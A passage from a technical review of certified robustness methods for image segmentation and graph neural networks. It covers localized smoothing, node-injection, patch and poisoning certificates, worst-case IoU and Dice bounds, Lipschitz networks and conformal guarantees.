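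The objection applies to localized smoothing in a moving car, but less to offline analysis, where 20 minutes per image may be acceptable. The number of copies can be cut only so far. For a 166 × 250 image at α = 0.01, a pixel needs at least 22 unanimous votes under Bonferroni's correction to get a label, so fifteen cells need at least 330 copies. Schuchardt and colleagues suggest looking for base certificates that need no sampling. The certificates of Zargarbashi and colleagues, which need less computation, would save the most here because the computation multiplies with the number of cells, but so far they cover only one label per image.

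### A variance-based certificate for zeros and ones

For graphs, where noise flips entries of a table, unequal noise is harder to handle. Earlier certificates require grouping the possible noisy graphs by probability ratio, and the number of groups grows exponentially with the number of different flip probabilities. Schuchardt and colleagues therefore developed a certificate that does not need this grouping.

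The smoothed model averages the network's scores over noisy copies of the input, instead of counting votes, and returns the class with the highest average. For each copy, the network gives the classes scores between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. Let μ be the returned class's average score and ζ the variance of its score over the copies.

Let π(z) be the probability of a noisy graph z when the input is clean, and π′(z) its probability when the input is the attacked graph. The quantity

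ρ = Σ π′(z)² / π(z), summed over all z,

measures how different the two clouds of noisy graphs are. It equals 1 if they are the same and grows with the attack. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the attack can lower the average score by at most √(ζ(ρ − 1)). The label is safe while the average stays above one half, which gives the condition

ρ < 1 + (μ − ½)² / ζ.

The paper's main text omits the square, but the proof includes it. When the score varies less (smaller ζ), the certificate holds against stronger attacks.

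Because the noise flips every entry independently, ρ is a product with one factor for each entry the attacker has changed. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the certificate gets the same form as for images: the weights of the changed entries must add up to less than η = ln(1 + (μ − ½)²/ζ). If the noise turns ones into zeros with probability θ⁻ and zeros into ones with probability θ⁺, the weights are:

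- for a deletion by the attacker, ln((1 − θ⁺)²/θ⁻ + (θ⁺)²/(1 − θ⁻));
- for an addition, ln((θ⁻)²/(1 − θ⁺) + (1 − θ⁻)²/θ⁺).

With θ⁺ = 0.01 and θ⁻ = 0.6, a deletion weighs 0.49 and an addition 2.80. A node with an average score of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.1 has η = ln 17 = 2.83, so the certificate covers up to five deletions or one addition. If the score were always either 0 or 1, an average of 0.9 would give a variance of 0.09 and an η of 1.02, so the certificate would cover up to two deletions and no additions.

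In practice the defender has to estimate μ and ζ from samples. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality gives a band that contains the whole distribution of the score with high probability. This band yields a lower bound on μ and an upper bound on ζ. With 100,000 copies and α = 0.01, it extends 0.005 in each direction.

The variance certificate also works with Gaussian noise, and it differs from the vote-based certificate only in η, not in the weights. Schuchardt and colleagues found that the vote-based certificate gives the larger η when nearly all copies agree but the scores are low. The variance certificate does better when a minority of copies is wrong and the rest are very confident. They used the vote-based certificate for their image experiments.

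### Results on citation graphs

The main graph experiment used APPNP on Citeseer. The network could use the entire graph, without the 64-node cut-off that the 2021 certificate required.

Schuchardt and colleagues divided the graph into five clusters with few links between them. To label the nodes of one cluster, they deleted features in the other clusters with a higher probability than in that cluster. The probability was higher for clusters with fewer links to the one being labelled, up to 0.95. This relies on linked papers usually having the same subject. The clusters depend on the links, so the attacker must not be able to change links. The experiments allow only changes to features.

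Both methods used 500,000 noisy copies in total, so localized smoothing had only 100,000 for each cluster. It still did better than ordinary smoothing with the certificate of Bojchevski and colleagues:

| Network and graph | Deleted features | Added features |
|---|---|---|
| APPNP, Citeseer | average radius up to three times as large, with accuracy up to 7 points higher | better, by a smaller margin |
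| Six-layer GCN, Citeseer | average radius at least 50% larger for some models | some uniformly smoothed models better |
| APPNP, Cora-ML | at least 50% larger with accuracy 8.6 points lower, or 20% larger with accuracy 2.8 points lower | some uniformly smoothed models better |

The six-layer GCN is deep enough that its receptive fields cover most or all of the graph, so the 2021 certificate would hardly help.

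Some of the gain comes from sources other than the shared budget. The variance certificate beat the older one for deletions even with uniform noise. In one comparison on Citeseer, counting localized certificates one by one gave better results than the most robust uniformly smoothed model at budgets of up to 15 deletions, and the program then raised certified accuracy for budgets of five or more. The 7-point gain in accuracy remained when both methods used the variance certificate, so it comes from the localized noise. Schuchardt and colleagues suspect that deleting many distant features keeps the network from relying on them.

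The weaker results for added features come largely from the variance certificate. For the GCN on Citeseer, the average radius of its base certificates was at least 50% below the best result with the older certificate, and the program could not make up the difference. The radius is small because added features have a high weight, as shown above. With θ⁺ = 0.01, the noise rarely adds a feature, so one added by the attacker stands out. Raising θ⁺ to 0.1 or 0.2 would lower the weight but add many random features to the sparse table.

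The method suits graphs better than images in these tests. A graph's links directly indicate which inputs matter to a node, whereas in an image this can only be guessed from the distance between cells.

### Whether current segmentation networks are local enough

Both image experiments used convolutional networks, in which every layer combines nearby values. Many newer segmentation networks are transformers, often chosen because they can combine information from anywhere in the image in a single layer. *Rethinking Semantic Segmentation from a Sequence-to-Sequence Perspective with Transformers* (2020) introduced one of the first, SETR, and describes the limited receptive fields of older networks as a weakness to overcome, although localized smoothing benefits from them.

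Measurements of how much of the input a transformer uses usually concern its effective receptive field, the region where changes noticeably affect a given output. *Resolution-Aware Design of Atrous Rates for Semantic Segmentation Networks* (2023) compared this field in four transformers. In SETR, Segmenter and DPT, the influence formed a bell-shaped pattern whose width differed between networks. In SegFormer, it covered a very small area. SegFormer still segments images very well, so high accuracy doesn't seem to require a large effective receptive field.

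But *SegFormer* (2021) reports that its model has a larger effective receptive field than DeepLabV3+, a close relative of the network that failed the Cityscapes test. The other finding compares SegFormer with other transformers, so the two are compatible. Together they suggest that even the most local of the four transformers may be no more local than DeepLabV3.

Transformers raise another difficulty because the region they use changes with the image. SegFormer's receptive field follows the shapes of roads, cars and buildings. *Segmenter* (2021) reports that its network gathers information from nearby for small objects, such as a lamp, and from far away for large ones, such as a road. Some parts of its first layer already use distant patches. A fixed grid cannot follow these shapes. Noise that did follow them would depend on the image, so an attacker who changed the image could also change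 the noise.

An effective receptive field is also only an indirect measure. Localized smoothing depends on whether labels stay the same when strong noise covers the rest of the image, and a network that is insensitive to tiny distant changes can still fail under heavy distant noise. An easy, direct test would be to add noise outside one cell and count how many labels inside it change, but none of these studies reports such a test for a transformer. Training with localized noise might also make a network more local, but the Cityscapes experiment did not include such training.

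### Later work on targeted noise

Researchers have since developed several parts of this approach separately. *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (Scholten et al., 2023) also adds noise in a more targeted way and reports better trade-offs between robustness and accuracy for images and graph nodes. However, it treats a model with many outputs as many separate models, so its certificates do not use the fact that the attacker has one budget for all outputs.

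In certified segmentation, Anani and colleagues returned to uniform noise in 2024 for their certificates of broader classes, and *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* did the same in 2025. Massena and colleagues propose, as future work, adding receptive fields to their Lipschitz certificate, which currently assumes that an attacker can change the scores of any pixels in any combination. This would bring locality into a method that needs no noisy copies. Schuchardt's 2026 dissertation, *Probabilistic Gray-Box Robustness Certification for Graph Neural Networks*, continues this line of work for graphs.

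## Collective certificates for inserted nodes, image patches and poisoned training data

The certificates so far assume an attacker who makes limited changes to the values in an existing image or graph. An attacker can also open fake accounts in a social network, put a printed sticker in front of a camera, or tamper with a model's training data. The attacker must still use a single attack against all predictions, so a collective certificate can again guarantee more robust predictions than certifying each one separately.

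### Inserted nodes

The 2021 certificate for graphs provides no gain when an attacker can add links. Lai, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Certified Robustness against Graph Injection Attacks*, make a gain possible by limiting how many links each new node can have. Their attacker can insert up to ρ nodes after training, with any features and at most τ links each, but cannot change the existing nodes or links.

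The smoothing randomly deletes links with probability p_e and nodes with probability p_n. An inserted node can influence a label only if a path from it to the labelled node survives these deletions. A path of ℓ links survives with probability q^ℓ, where q = (1 − p_e)(1 − p_n). The certificate assumes the worst about the network, namely that a single message from an inserted node is enough to change the vote. Let c be the gap between the vote shares of the two leading labels. If a message arrives with probability below c/2, the leader stays ahead. Treating the paths as independent can only overstate this probability, and taking logarithms then gives a sum over all paths from inserted nodes:

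Σ −ln(1 − q^ℓ) < −ln(1 − c/2).

With p_e = 0.9 and p_n = 0.8, q is 0.02. Each direct link then adds 0.0202 to the sum, and each two-link path adds 0.0004. A label with unanimous votes has a limit of ln 2 = 0.693, so it takes 35 direct links to exceed that limit.

The attacker has ρτ link ends to distribute among all the labels. The optimisation problem is to choose the inserted nodes' links, to existing nodes and to one another, so that as many target labels as possible exceed their limits.

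#### From a quadratic problem to a linear one

For a two-layer network, most of this problem is linear. The exception is a path from one inserted node through another to a target. It exists only if the attacker makes both links, so the problem contains a product xy of two unknowns, each 0 or 1. The standard remedy replaces the product by a new variable w with the constraints

w ≤ x, w ≤ y and x + y − w ≤ 1.

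These constraints force w to equal xy when x and y are 0 or 1. Letting all variables take fractional values, as in the 2021 certificate, then gives a linear program whose bound is still valid.

This needs about ρ² new variables per target, or nearly two million for 140 inserted nodes and 100 targets. Lai and colleagues noticed that only the number of links each inserted node has to other inserted nodes matters, not which ones it links to. Using that number as the unknown reduces the new variables to 14,000. At 160 inserted nodes, the smaller program took under 90 seconds, compared with about 1,000 seconds for the larger one. The smaller program also gave better bounds, raising the certified share from 18% to 56% in one setting on Cora-ML with 140 inserted nodes.

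#### Results

The tests used 100 correctly labelled target nodes at a time. These are the results on Citeseer, with τ = 4 and the deletion probabilities above:

| Inserted nodes | Naive count | Collective, smaller program | Estimate from direct links |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 97.0% | 98% |
| 50 | 0% | 93.0% | 94% |
| 100 | 0% | 86.2% | 88% |
| 140 | 0% | 81.2% | 84% |

The last column is calculated by division. With 140 inserted nodes, the attacker has 560 links. At about 34.3 links per label, these break 16 of the 100 labels. Two-link paths and votes that are not unanimous probably account for the rest.

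With 20 inserted nodes, the collective count is lower than the naive one. The attacker cannot actually break any label, since 20 nodes supply at most 20 direct links to any target, but the relaxed problem lets it break fractions of several labels. Setting aside the unbreakable labels before solving, as localized smoothing does, would fix this. Lai and colleagues suggest using both certificates, which requires no extra sampling.

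The comparison reflects different derivations as well as different ways of counting, because the naive column comes from an earlier certificate. On Cora-ML with both deletion probabilities at 0.9, the earlier certificate covered all targets against 100 inserted nodes, while the collective one covered 90%. Relaxation cannot explain that gap, because under the newer certificate's condition, 69 direct links break any label, and a naive count based on that condition would have been zero.

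With q = 0.02, the deletion also removes all but one in fifty messages from genuine neighbours, so the network can make little use of the graph. Lai and colleagues excluded settings in which accuracy fell below that of a network that ignores the links.

### Image patches

A patch attack replaces every pixel inside one rectangle with any values the attacker chooses. The defender knows the rectangle's maximum size but not its position. Even a patch covering only 1% of the image makes a change far too large to fall within a certified ℓ2 radius. *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues, 2022) shows an example in which a small patch changes the labels over a large part of the image.

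Their defence, Demasked Smoothing, masks parts of the image instead of adding random noise. An inpainting network fills in the hidden parts from what remains, and an ordinary segmentation network then labels each reconstructed image. If a mask covers the whole patch, the patch has no effect on that reconstruction. The hidden parts must be filled in because segmentation has to label those pixels too.

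#### Detecting a patch

For detection, each mask hides one vertical strip, and the strips overlap so that at least one covers the whole patch wherever it lies. In an image 512 pixels wide, ten 100-pixel strips starting 50 pixels apart are enough for a patch 51 pixels wide.

The system returns the ordinary segmentation and raises an alert at every pixel where any masked version gives a different label. Suppose a pixel has no alert on either the clean or the attacked image. Masking the strip that covers the patch produces the same reconstruction from both images, and so the same label. The ordinary label matches this one in both cases, so the attack cannot have changed it. An attacker can still cause alerts, but cannot change a certified pixel's label without causing one there.

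#### Recovering the labels

Recovery aims to return the right label despite the patch. The method divides the image into columns as wide as the patch and shows each column in only one of five masked versions. A patch can touch at most two neighbouring columns, so it can affect at most two versions. If all five versions agree on a pixel's label, any patch leaves at least three of those votes unchanged.

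Each version shows only a fifth of the image, so recovery reduces accuracy far more. On ADE20K, a collection with 150 classes, it lowered the same network's mean IoU on clean images from 53% to 25%, whereas detection leaves the segmentation unchanged. On average, detection certified 64% of pixels with correct labels against a patch covering 1% of the image, and recovery certified 46% against a patch half that size. Vertical strips worked better than horizontal ones, which certified 58% for detection and 32% for recovery. Yatsura and colleagues attribute this to the horizon, since a vertical strip of a typical photograph crosses most of the background.

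#### What a collective count would add

Each pixel is evaluated separately for these percentages and must withstand a patch in every position, even though all pixels face the same patch in a single position. A collective count follows from the detection proof, although the paper doesn't compute one.

Let A_k be the set of pixels at which masked version k agrees with the ordinary segmentation of the clean image. The published method certifies only the pixels that belong to all these sets. For a patch hidden by strip k, however, the proof uses only version k on the clean side. Every pixel in A_k is then safe from an undetected change, even if another version disagrees there. The collective count is therefore at least

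min over k of |A_k|,

the number of agreeing pixels in the worst single version. No solver is needed, because the defender can check all the strips in turn.

On ADE20K, about 20% of correctly labelled pixels had a false alert on clean images. Suppose an image has that rate and ten strips. If filling in each strip changes the labels of a different 2% of the pixels, the naive count is 80% and the collective count is 98%. If one strip accounts for the full 20%, both counts are 80%. Filling in a strip probably changes mainly the labels in and near it, so some gain is likely, but its size would have to be measured. The collective count would improve the guarantee without removing the false alerts.

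A similar count works for recovery. If four of the five versions agree on a pixel, that pixel is safe when the patch touches the dissenting version, because three votes for its label remain unaffected. This is the case for two of the five pairs of neighbouring columns. If 50% of pixels have unanimous votes and another 20% have one dissenter, spread evenly over the versions, the share of pixels counted as safe rises from 50% to 58%.

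### Poisoned training data

In a poisoning attack, the attacker alters the training data before the model is trained. All later predictions usually come from a single training run, so the one-attack argument fits especially well here.

#### Votes from separately trained models

Bagging trains many sub-classifiers on different parts of the training data and returns their majority vote. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, consider an attacker who can insert, delete or modify a limited number of training examples. They assume that the attacker fully controls any sub-classifier whose training data has changed. All test predictions share the same sub-classifiers, and the optimisation problem is to find which ones the attacker should control to change as many majority votes as possible.

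Ordinary bagging draws its subsets at random, so one example may appear in many of them. Chen and colleagues instead assign examples by a hash, a fixed calculation on the example. In the simplest version, each example belongs to one subset. An insertion or deletion then affects one sub-classifier, and a modification affects at most two, because the altered example may move to another subset. The solver searches only sets of sub-classifiers, which are far fewer than the possible sets of poisoned examples.

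For example, suppose five sub-classifiers vote between two classes for each of three images. The winning votes come from sub-classifiers 1, 2 and 3 for the first image, 1, 4 and 5 for the second, and 2, 4 and 5 for the third. An attacker who controls one sub-classifier can change any single result, so the naive count of certified predictions is zero. But no sub-classifier belongs to all three majorities, so at least one prediction always survives.

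The example also suggests why the gains from bagging are modest. Any two majorities among the same voters share at least one voter, so attacks on different predictions help each other as well as compete. The table gives the share of 10,000 test predictions certified as unchanged. An insertion or deletion uses one unit of the budget and a modification uses two.

| Data | Sub-classifiers | Budget | Naive | Collective |
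|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank (records in two classes) | 20 | 1 | 96.0% | 97.2% |
| Bank | 20 | 5 | 46.9% | 49.3% |
| FMNIST (pictures of clothing) | 100 | 5 | 95.4% | 96.3% |
| FMNIST | 100 | 25 | 78.2% | 80.4% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 100 | 5 | 76.9% | 81.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 25 | 25.9% | 29.9% |

For the two image collections, the full problem was too large to solve in the time allowed. Chen and colleagues split the test set into small groups, let the attacker poison the data separately for each group, and added up the damage. This overstates the attack, so the bound is still valid. With one image per group, the bound would equal the naive count. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 5, splitting gave 81.4%, while stopping the solver early on the whole test set gave 77.4%.

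#### Exact certificates against flipped labels

Bagging certificates assume that an affected sub-classifier could make any prediction. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* instead analyzes the model that training on the altered data would produce. The attacker flips a limited share of the labels used to train a graph network, and all test predictions come from the same resulting model.

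The method uses the known result that an extremely wide network, trained with a suitable loss, makes the same predictions as a support vector machine, a classifier whose training is a convex optimisation problem. A set of equations and inequalities fully describes the solution of this problem. The method puts these conditions into a mixed-integer program together with the unknown label flips, and adds a yes-or-no variable for whether each test prediction changes. The products in this program can be rewritten exactly as linear constraints, so the answer is the true worst case rather than a bound.

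One test used the two largest classes of Cora-ML, with 20 labelled training nodes and 50 test nodes. With four of the 20 labels flipped, no prediction from any graph network could be certified individually, but the collective certificate guaranteed that at least 44% of a GCN's predictions would stay the same. That share was 86% with one flip, 56% with two and 47% with three, stayed between 42% and 44% from four flips to six, and dropped to 8% with ten.

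The paper does not establish what causes this plateau. One possible explanation is that flips that push the model towards one class cannot change predictions already in that class. On Polblogs, another two-class graph, the GCN's share also stayed at 42% as the proportion of flipped labels rose from 15% to 30%. If this explanation is right, an attacker is limited by the need to choose a direction as well as by the number of labels it can flip. Certificates built from radii cannot account for this conflict between directions, but an exact certificate does.

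The method is limited to small problems because exact certificates take a long time to compute. A collective certificate for this graph took 4.2 hours on average and in rare cases up to three days. The certificate is exact only for infinitely wide networks. For finite networks, it holds with high probability if they are wide enough, but nobody has computed the constants needed to determine the required width.

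#### Larger graphs

Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, put the limit of the exact method at 100 to 200 training labels, and return to voting to handle more. They divide the labelled nodes into groups by a hash of their features and train one network per group. Graphs have few labels to divide, so with 80 groups on Cora-ML, each network gets only about ten. The vote is then right for about 40% of nodes, compared with 79% for a single GCN trained on all the labels. To make up for this, each network creates extra labels from its own group by spreading the known labels along links and then adding its most confident predictions, which restores accuracy to about 80%.

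Gosch and colleagues certify each node separately. But a flipped label affects only one group's network, and the votes at all nodes come from the same 80 networks. Chen and colleagues' program handles this situation, so the same votes could also yield a collective count.

Whether that count would be much higher depends on how much the attacks on different nodes compete for the same budget. All the gains in these cases depend on such competition, which a change in the threat model can remove. If inserted nodes could have unlimited links, 35 of them could link to every node in the Citeseer test and break all the labels at once. In bagging, one training example used by more than half of the sub-classifiers could change every prediction. The collective count would then be zero, just like the naive one.

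## Worst-case accuracy, IoU and Dice for a whole image

A count of stable pixels treats every pixel alike. A doctor measuring a tumour needs a guarantee on a score that compares the predicted area with the true one. For one class, say lesion, let TP be the number of lesion pixels that the model labels as lesion, FN the number of lesion pixels it misses, and FP the number of other pixels it wrongly labels as lesion. The usual scores are:

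- pixel accuracy = correctly labelled pixels of all classes / all pixels
- IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)
- Dice = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Dice equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so it is never lower than IoU. Both metrics rank two segmentations of the same image in the same order. Neither counts correctly labelled background pixels. If a lesion fills 1% of an image, a model that labels every pixel as background has an accuracy of 99% and a Dice score of 0.

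### The worst label for every abstained pixel

To turn certified pixels into a guaranteed score, one lets the attacker choose the label of every pixel that has no certificate. The worst choice for an abstained lesion pixel is background, and for an abstained background pixel it is lesion. Suppose the class has G true pixels, of which T have a correct certificate. Outside the class, F pixels have a certificate for the wrong label "lesion" and U pixels have none. Then, for every attack within the certified radius,

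IoU ≥ T / (G + F + U) and Dice ≥ 2T / (G + T + F + U).

The bound on accuracy is the number of correctly certified pixels divided by the number of all pixels.

Suppose an image of 10,000 pixels contains 1,000 lesion pixels. The method certifies 700 of them correctly and abstains on the other 300. It also abstains on 200 background pixels and certifies the rest of the background correctly.

| Treatment of abstained pixels | TP | FN | FP | Accuracy | IoU | Dice |
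|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out of the score | 700 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Counted as background | 700 | 300 | 0 | 97% | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Worst label for each | 700 | 300 | 200 | 95% | 0.58 | 0.74 |

Leaving the pixels out rewards abstention. A model that certified a single lesion pixel and abstained on the other 999 would also score 1.00.

The bounds hold if the system labels the attacked image by majority vote. A thresholded model may abstain at a certified pixel in the attacked image, and if the system treats abstentions as background, all 700 lesion pixels could disappear. For such a system, T may include only pixels that meet the stricter condition pᵢ > Φ(2Φ⁻¹(τ)). But U also shrinks, to the abstained background pixels where "lesion" already had a majority on the clean image.

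### Which convention the published figures use

*Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* counts an abstained pixel as an error in its certified accuracy, so that figure is a true worst case. The certified IoU in the same tables is not a worst case, because it leaves out the "no answer" class. An abstained pixel therefore counts as missed for its true class but never as a false positive for another. This way of counting gives the second row of the table, where Dice is 0.82 instead of 0.74.

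*Certification of Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Segmentation* (Laousy, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) also ignores the abstain class in its certified Dice. It builds on the same definitions, so it probably uses the 0.82 convention too, though its wording could also mean that abstained pixels are left out altogether. Schuchardt and colleagues avoid the problem by using mean IoU only for prediction quality and certified accuracy for robustness.

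The difference can be large for small classes. SegCertify abstains on 11% of pixels in full-size Cityscapes images. Suppose a class covers 1% of an image, all its pixels have correct certificates, and all the abstentions lie outside it. The published convention gives an IoU of 1.00, but the worst-case IoU is 1/(1 + 11), or 0.08.

With many classes, these worst cases cannot all happen at once. An attacker can turn an abstained road pixel into a pole or a car, but not both. The average of the class bounds is therefore a valid lower bound on mean IoU, but no attack can reach it. The bound also depends on how IoU is averaged. Fischer and colleagues compute IoU for each image and class separately, so in a street without trains, a single abstained pixel that becomes "train" gives that class an IoU of 0. Schuchardt and colleagues first add up the pixels of the whole collection, so one pixel barely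 changes the IoU.

A collective certificate, by contrast, gives the number of stable pixels but not their location. In the example, where at most 500 pixels can change, the worst case is that all 500 are lesion pixels, because losing a true positive lowers Dice more than adding a false positive. Dice is then at least 1,000/1,500, or 0.67. A tighter bound requires including the score itself in the attacker's optimisation problem.

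### Networks whose output changes slowly

Massena and colleagues did this in December 2025 for Lipschitz networks. A network f is L-Lipschitz if

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖

for all inputs x and x′. Here f(x) is the list of all the scores that the network gives to all classes at all pixels, before it picks a label. If L = 1, changing the image by 0.1 in ℓ2 norm moves this whole list by at most 0.1.

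Computing the smallest valid L for an ordinary network is intractable in general. Multiplying the limits of its layers gives a valid L, but usually one too large to be useful. Massena and colleagues therefore constrain every layer so that it can neither stretch differences nor shrink them much. They halve the sum wherever the network adds the outputs of two branches, and replace the usual normalisation of each layer's values with a version that only centres them. They use the DeepLabV3 architecture and leave out transformers, because standard attention layers have no limit on how much they can stretch differences.

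The margin of a pixel is the gap M between its two highest scores. The cheapest way to close the gap is to lower the first score by M/2 and raise the second by M/2, which is a change of length M/√2. The image must then change by at least

r = M / (√2 · L),

which is the pixel's radius. With L = 1 and scores of 1.3 for road and 1.0 for pavement, r is 0.21. There is no noise, no vote and no α. The guarantee is certain, it applies to the network itself, and every pixel gets a label.

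### Two questions about one score

A certificate can bound the damage from a given noise budget or the noise needed to cause a given amount of damage. Massena (2026), in *Fast Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, frames both as an attacker's questions: how low can noise of norm 0.25 push the accuracy, and how much noise does it take to lower the accuracy by 30%? Both questions apply to any score h.

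For the first question, the exact answer is the lowest value of h over all images within ε of the clean one. Nobody can compute this, so the method instead finds the lowest value over all changes to the list of scores of length up to Lε. Every real attack produces such a change, so this value is a valid lower bound on the exact answer.

For pixel accuracy the attacker's problem is a knapsack problem. Changing pixel i costs rᵢ², the total budget is ε², and pixels that are already wrong cost nothing. The attacker does best by taking the cheapest pixels first. Suppose five correct pixels have radii of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.30, and ε is 0.2:

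| Pixels changed, cheapest first | Total cost | Budget needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0025 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.0125 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.0350 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.0750 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.1650 | 0.41 |

The attacker can spend 0.04 and so changes three pixels, which leaves two certified. The last column answers the second question. Making four of the five pixels wrong takes a budget of at least 0.27. (For accuracy, the paper's general formula for this second question has a slip. To push accuracy below γ, the attacker must make more than a share 1 − γ of the pixels wrong, but the formula uses γ.)

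The same sorting works for any chosen set of pixels. It bounds the false negative rate, FN/(TP + FN), when applied only to the true lesion pixels. It can also be applied to a region that the network has labelled as one object, to bound how much of the object an attack could erase. This second bound needs no true labels, so a deployed system can compute it for every image.

Massena and colleagues tested the false negative rate on Kvasir-SEG, a set of endoscopy images with polyps. With a budget of 0.1, an attack could make the network miss at most 61% of polyp pixels on average, and with 0.3 at most 87%. In the answers to the second question, missing 85% takes an average budget of 0.56. Both results can be true because the first uses the same budget for every image, while the second averages budgets across images, so a few very stable images can raise it. The first result is safer to rely on,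 because an average budget of 0.56 does not guarantee that any particular image is protected up to that budget.

#### IoU under attack

IoU falls both when true positives leave the class and when other pixels join it, and the two kinds of change compete for the same budget. The method tries every split. For each number of true positives removed, cheapest first, it spends the rest of the budget on the cheapest false positives, and it keeps the lowest IoU it finds. These are the results for the class "person" on Cityscapes:

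| Budget ε | Lowest possible IoU |
|---|---|
| 0 | 47.4% |
| 0.01 | 31.8% |
| 0.025 | 21.2% |
| 0.05 | 11.4% |
| 0.10 | 3.8% |

At a budget of 0.10, certified pixel accuracy on Cityscapes is still 81.8%, which hides that the guarantee for pedestrians has almost vanished. The true bounds may be weaker still, because the paper's appendix omits the division by √2 when it gives the budget needed to change a pixel. If the program omits it too, each IoU bound holds only for a budget about 30% smaller than stated.

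### How much the shared budget contributes

The bound accounts for all pixels facing the same attack, because each changed pixel uses up part of ε². In the five-pixel example, checking each pixel separately would certify only one pixel instead of two.

The effect is far greater on real images. Certified accuracy on Cityscapes falls from 81.80% at ε = 0.10 to 77.34% at ε = 0.17. In an image of 1024 × 1024 pixels, the difference is about 46,800 pixels, for which the attacker uses 0.17² − 0.10² = 0.0189 of the squared budget. Each pixel therefore uses about 4 × 10⁻⁷ on average, which corresponds to a radius of 0.0006. If these pixels were certified one by one, they would be lost at a budget nearly 300 times smaller than 0.17. They remain in the count only because the attacker's budget is too small to change all of them together.

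A small object gets much less protection. A patch of 45 × 45 such pixels, about the size of a distant pedestrian, has a guarantee only up to 45 × 0.0006, or about 0.03. This fits the steep fall in the IoU for "person". SegCertify's certificate is stronger for small objects because it identifies the individual pixels whose predictions hold at 0.17.

The bound may allow for score changes that no image can produce. On 500 pet photographs, Massena and colleagues compared the certified accuracy with the accuracy under the best of three attacks, and the gap widened as the budget grew. They give infeasible score changes as one reason. Another possible reason is that the attacks missed the worst image.

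### Speed, and what it costs

| Budget ε | Method | Network runs | Certified accuracy | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Lipschitz network | 1 | 81.8% | about 0.1 |
| 0.10 | SegCertify | 60 | 53.5% | 59.8 |
| 0.10 | SegCertify | 80 | 83.1% | 62.1 |
| 0.17 | Lipschitz network | 1 | 77.3% | about 0.1 |
| 0.17 | SegCertify | 120 | 84.8% | 63.3 |

The 600-fold advantage comes from these times. But going from 60 to 120 runs added only 3.5 seconds, so most of the minute must be spent on something other than running the network, probably computing a p-value for each of a million pixels. A p-value here depends only on the number of votes, so these calculations could be replaced by a table of 121 values, computed once. SegCertify would then need perhaps 7 seconds per image, which is still too slow for a car, and the advantage would be closer to 70-fold.

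Smoothing does better than the Lipschitz bound with 120 runs because it can use a more accurate network. Massena and colleagues applied both methods to the same Lipschitz network, on small pet photographs at ε = 0.1. Smoothing then had to run the network on more than 1,000 noisy copies of each image to certify more pixels than the Lipschitz bound, and it took about 2,000 times as long.

The method makes the network less accurate. Trained purely for accuracy on Cityscapes, the Lipschitz version of DeepLabV3 labelled 92.1% of pixels correctly and reached a mean IoU of 51.8%, compared with 94.4% and 64.6% for the ordinary version. The larger loss in IoU suggests that accuracy drops most on small classes. The Lipschitz network's margins were still too small for useful certificates, so Massena and colleagues trained another with larger margins and lower accuracy. They acknowledge that their networks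 do not match smoothing when it can use many copies or a diffusion denoiser. Training takes about 9% longer with large batches of images.

### Guarantees for randomly drawn changes

Smoothing and Lipschitz bounds cover every change within the budget. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, by Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, instead covers most changes drawn at random. It uses conformal inference, which predicts a range for a new measurement from the ranking of earlier ones.

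In the Cityscapes test, the method works as follows for each image:

1. Draw random changes of the image from within the permitted distance, run the network on each, and record every score's average and its largest deviation from that average.
2. Draw 921 further changes. For each, divide every score's deviation from its average by its largest deviation in step 1, and record only the highest of these ratios.
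3. Take the second largest of the 921 recorded ratios, and use it to set a range around the average of every score.
4. Certify a pixel if the range of its original label lies entirely above the ranges of all other classes.

The network produces about 2.5 million scores, one for each of 19 classes at every pixel of a 256 × 512 map, and the single ratio recorded for each draw covers all of them.

The guarantee combines a confidence level, which accounts for chance in the 921 draws, with the probability that the ranges hold for the next draw. The ranges cover less than 99% of future draws only if fewer than two of the 921 ratios fell in the top 1% of all possible ratios, which happens about once in 1,000 sets of 921 draws. The paper claims a more cautious 99.7% confidence. More draws allow stronger guarantees. *Scaling Data-Driven Probabilistic Robustness Analysis for Semantic Segmentation Neural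 Networks*, by Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, gives an example with 200,000 draws, in which the third largest value covers 99.99% of future draws with more than 99.9999% confidence.

Separate ranges for millions of scores form a box, which can be much larger than the region the outputs occupy. The newer paper therefore adds a "clipping block". It takes the outputs from up to 4,000 random changes, reduces them to their main directions of variation, and finds the smallest convex shape that contains them. It then moves each new output to the nearest point of this shape and sets ranges only for the remaining error. In a check with a million random changes to one street scene from CamVid, about three in a million outputs fell outside the guaranteed ranges, while the method allows one in a thousand. The guaranteed ranges were about twice as wide as those observed.

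#### The comparison with smoothing

On Cityscapes, the simple version, without the clipping block, took 210 seconds per image and left less than 0.1% of pixels uncertified, far fewer than SegCertify. This share hardly rose between radii of 0.17 and 0.82, a sign that random changes are mild.

To a first approximation, a random change of size 0.82 to a full-size Cityscapes image moves a score only as much as an attack of size 0.0003. The attack changes the image in the direction that changes the score fastest. The image has 6.3 million colour values, so typically only 1/√(6.3 million), or about 1/2,500, of a random change's size lies along that direction.

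The conformal certificate bounds how often random disturbances of a given size would alter the map, which is useful for sensor noise if the noise resembles the sampled disturbances. It also has the advantage of applying to the original network instead of a smoothed one. Smoothing and Lipschitz certificates cover deliberate attempts to alter the certified labels. The conformal guarantee leaves out 1% of changes, and an attacker can choose from those.

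### Guarantees about new images

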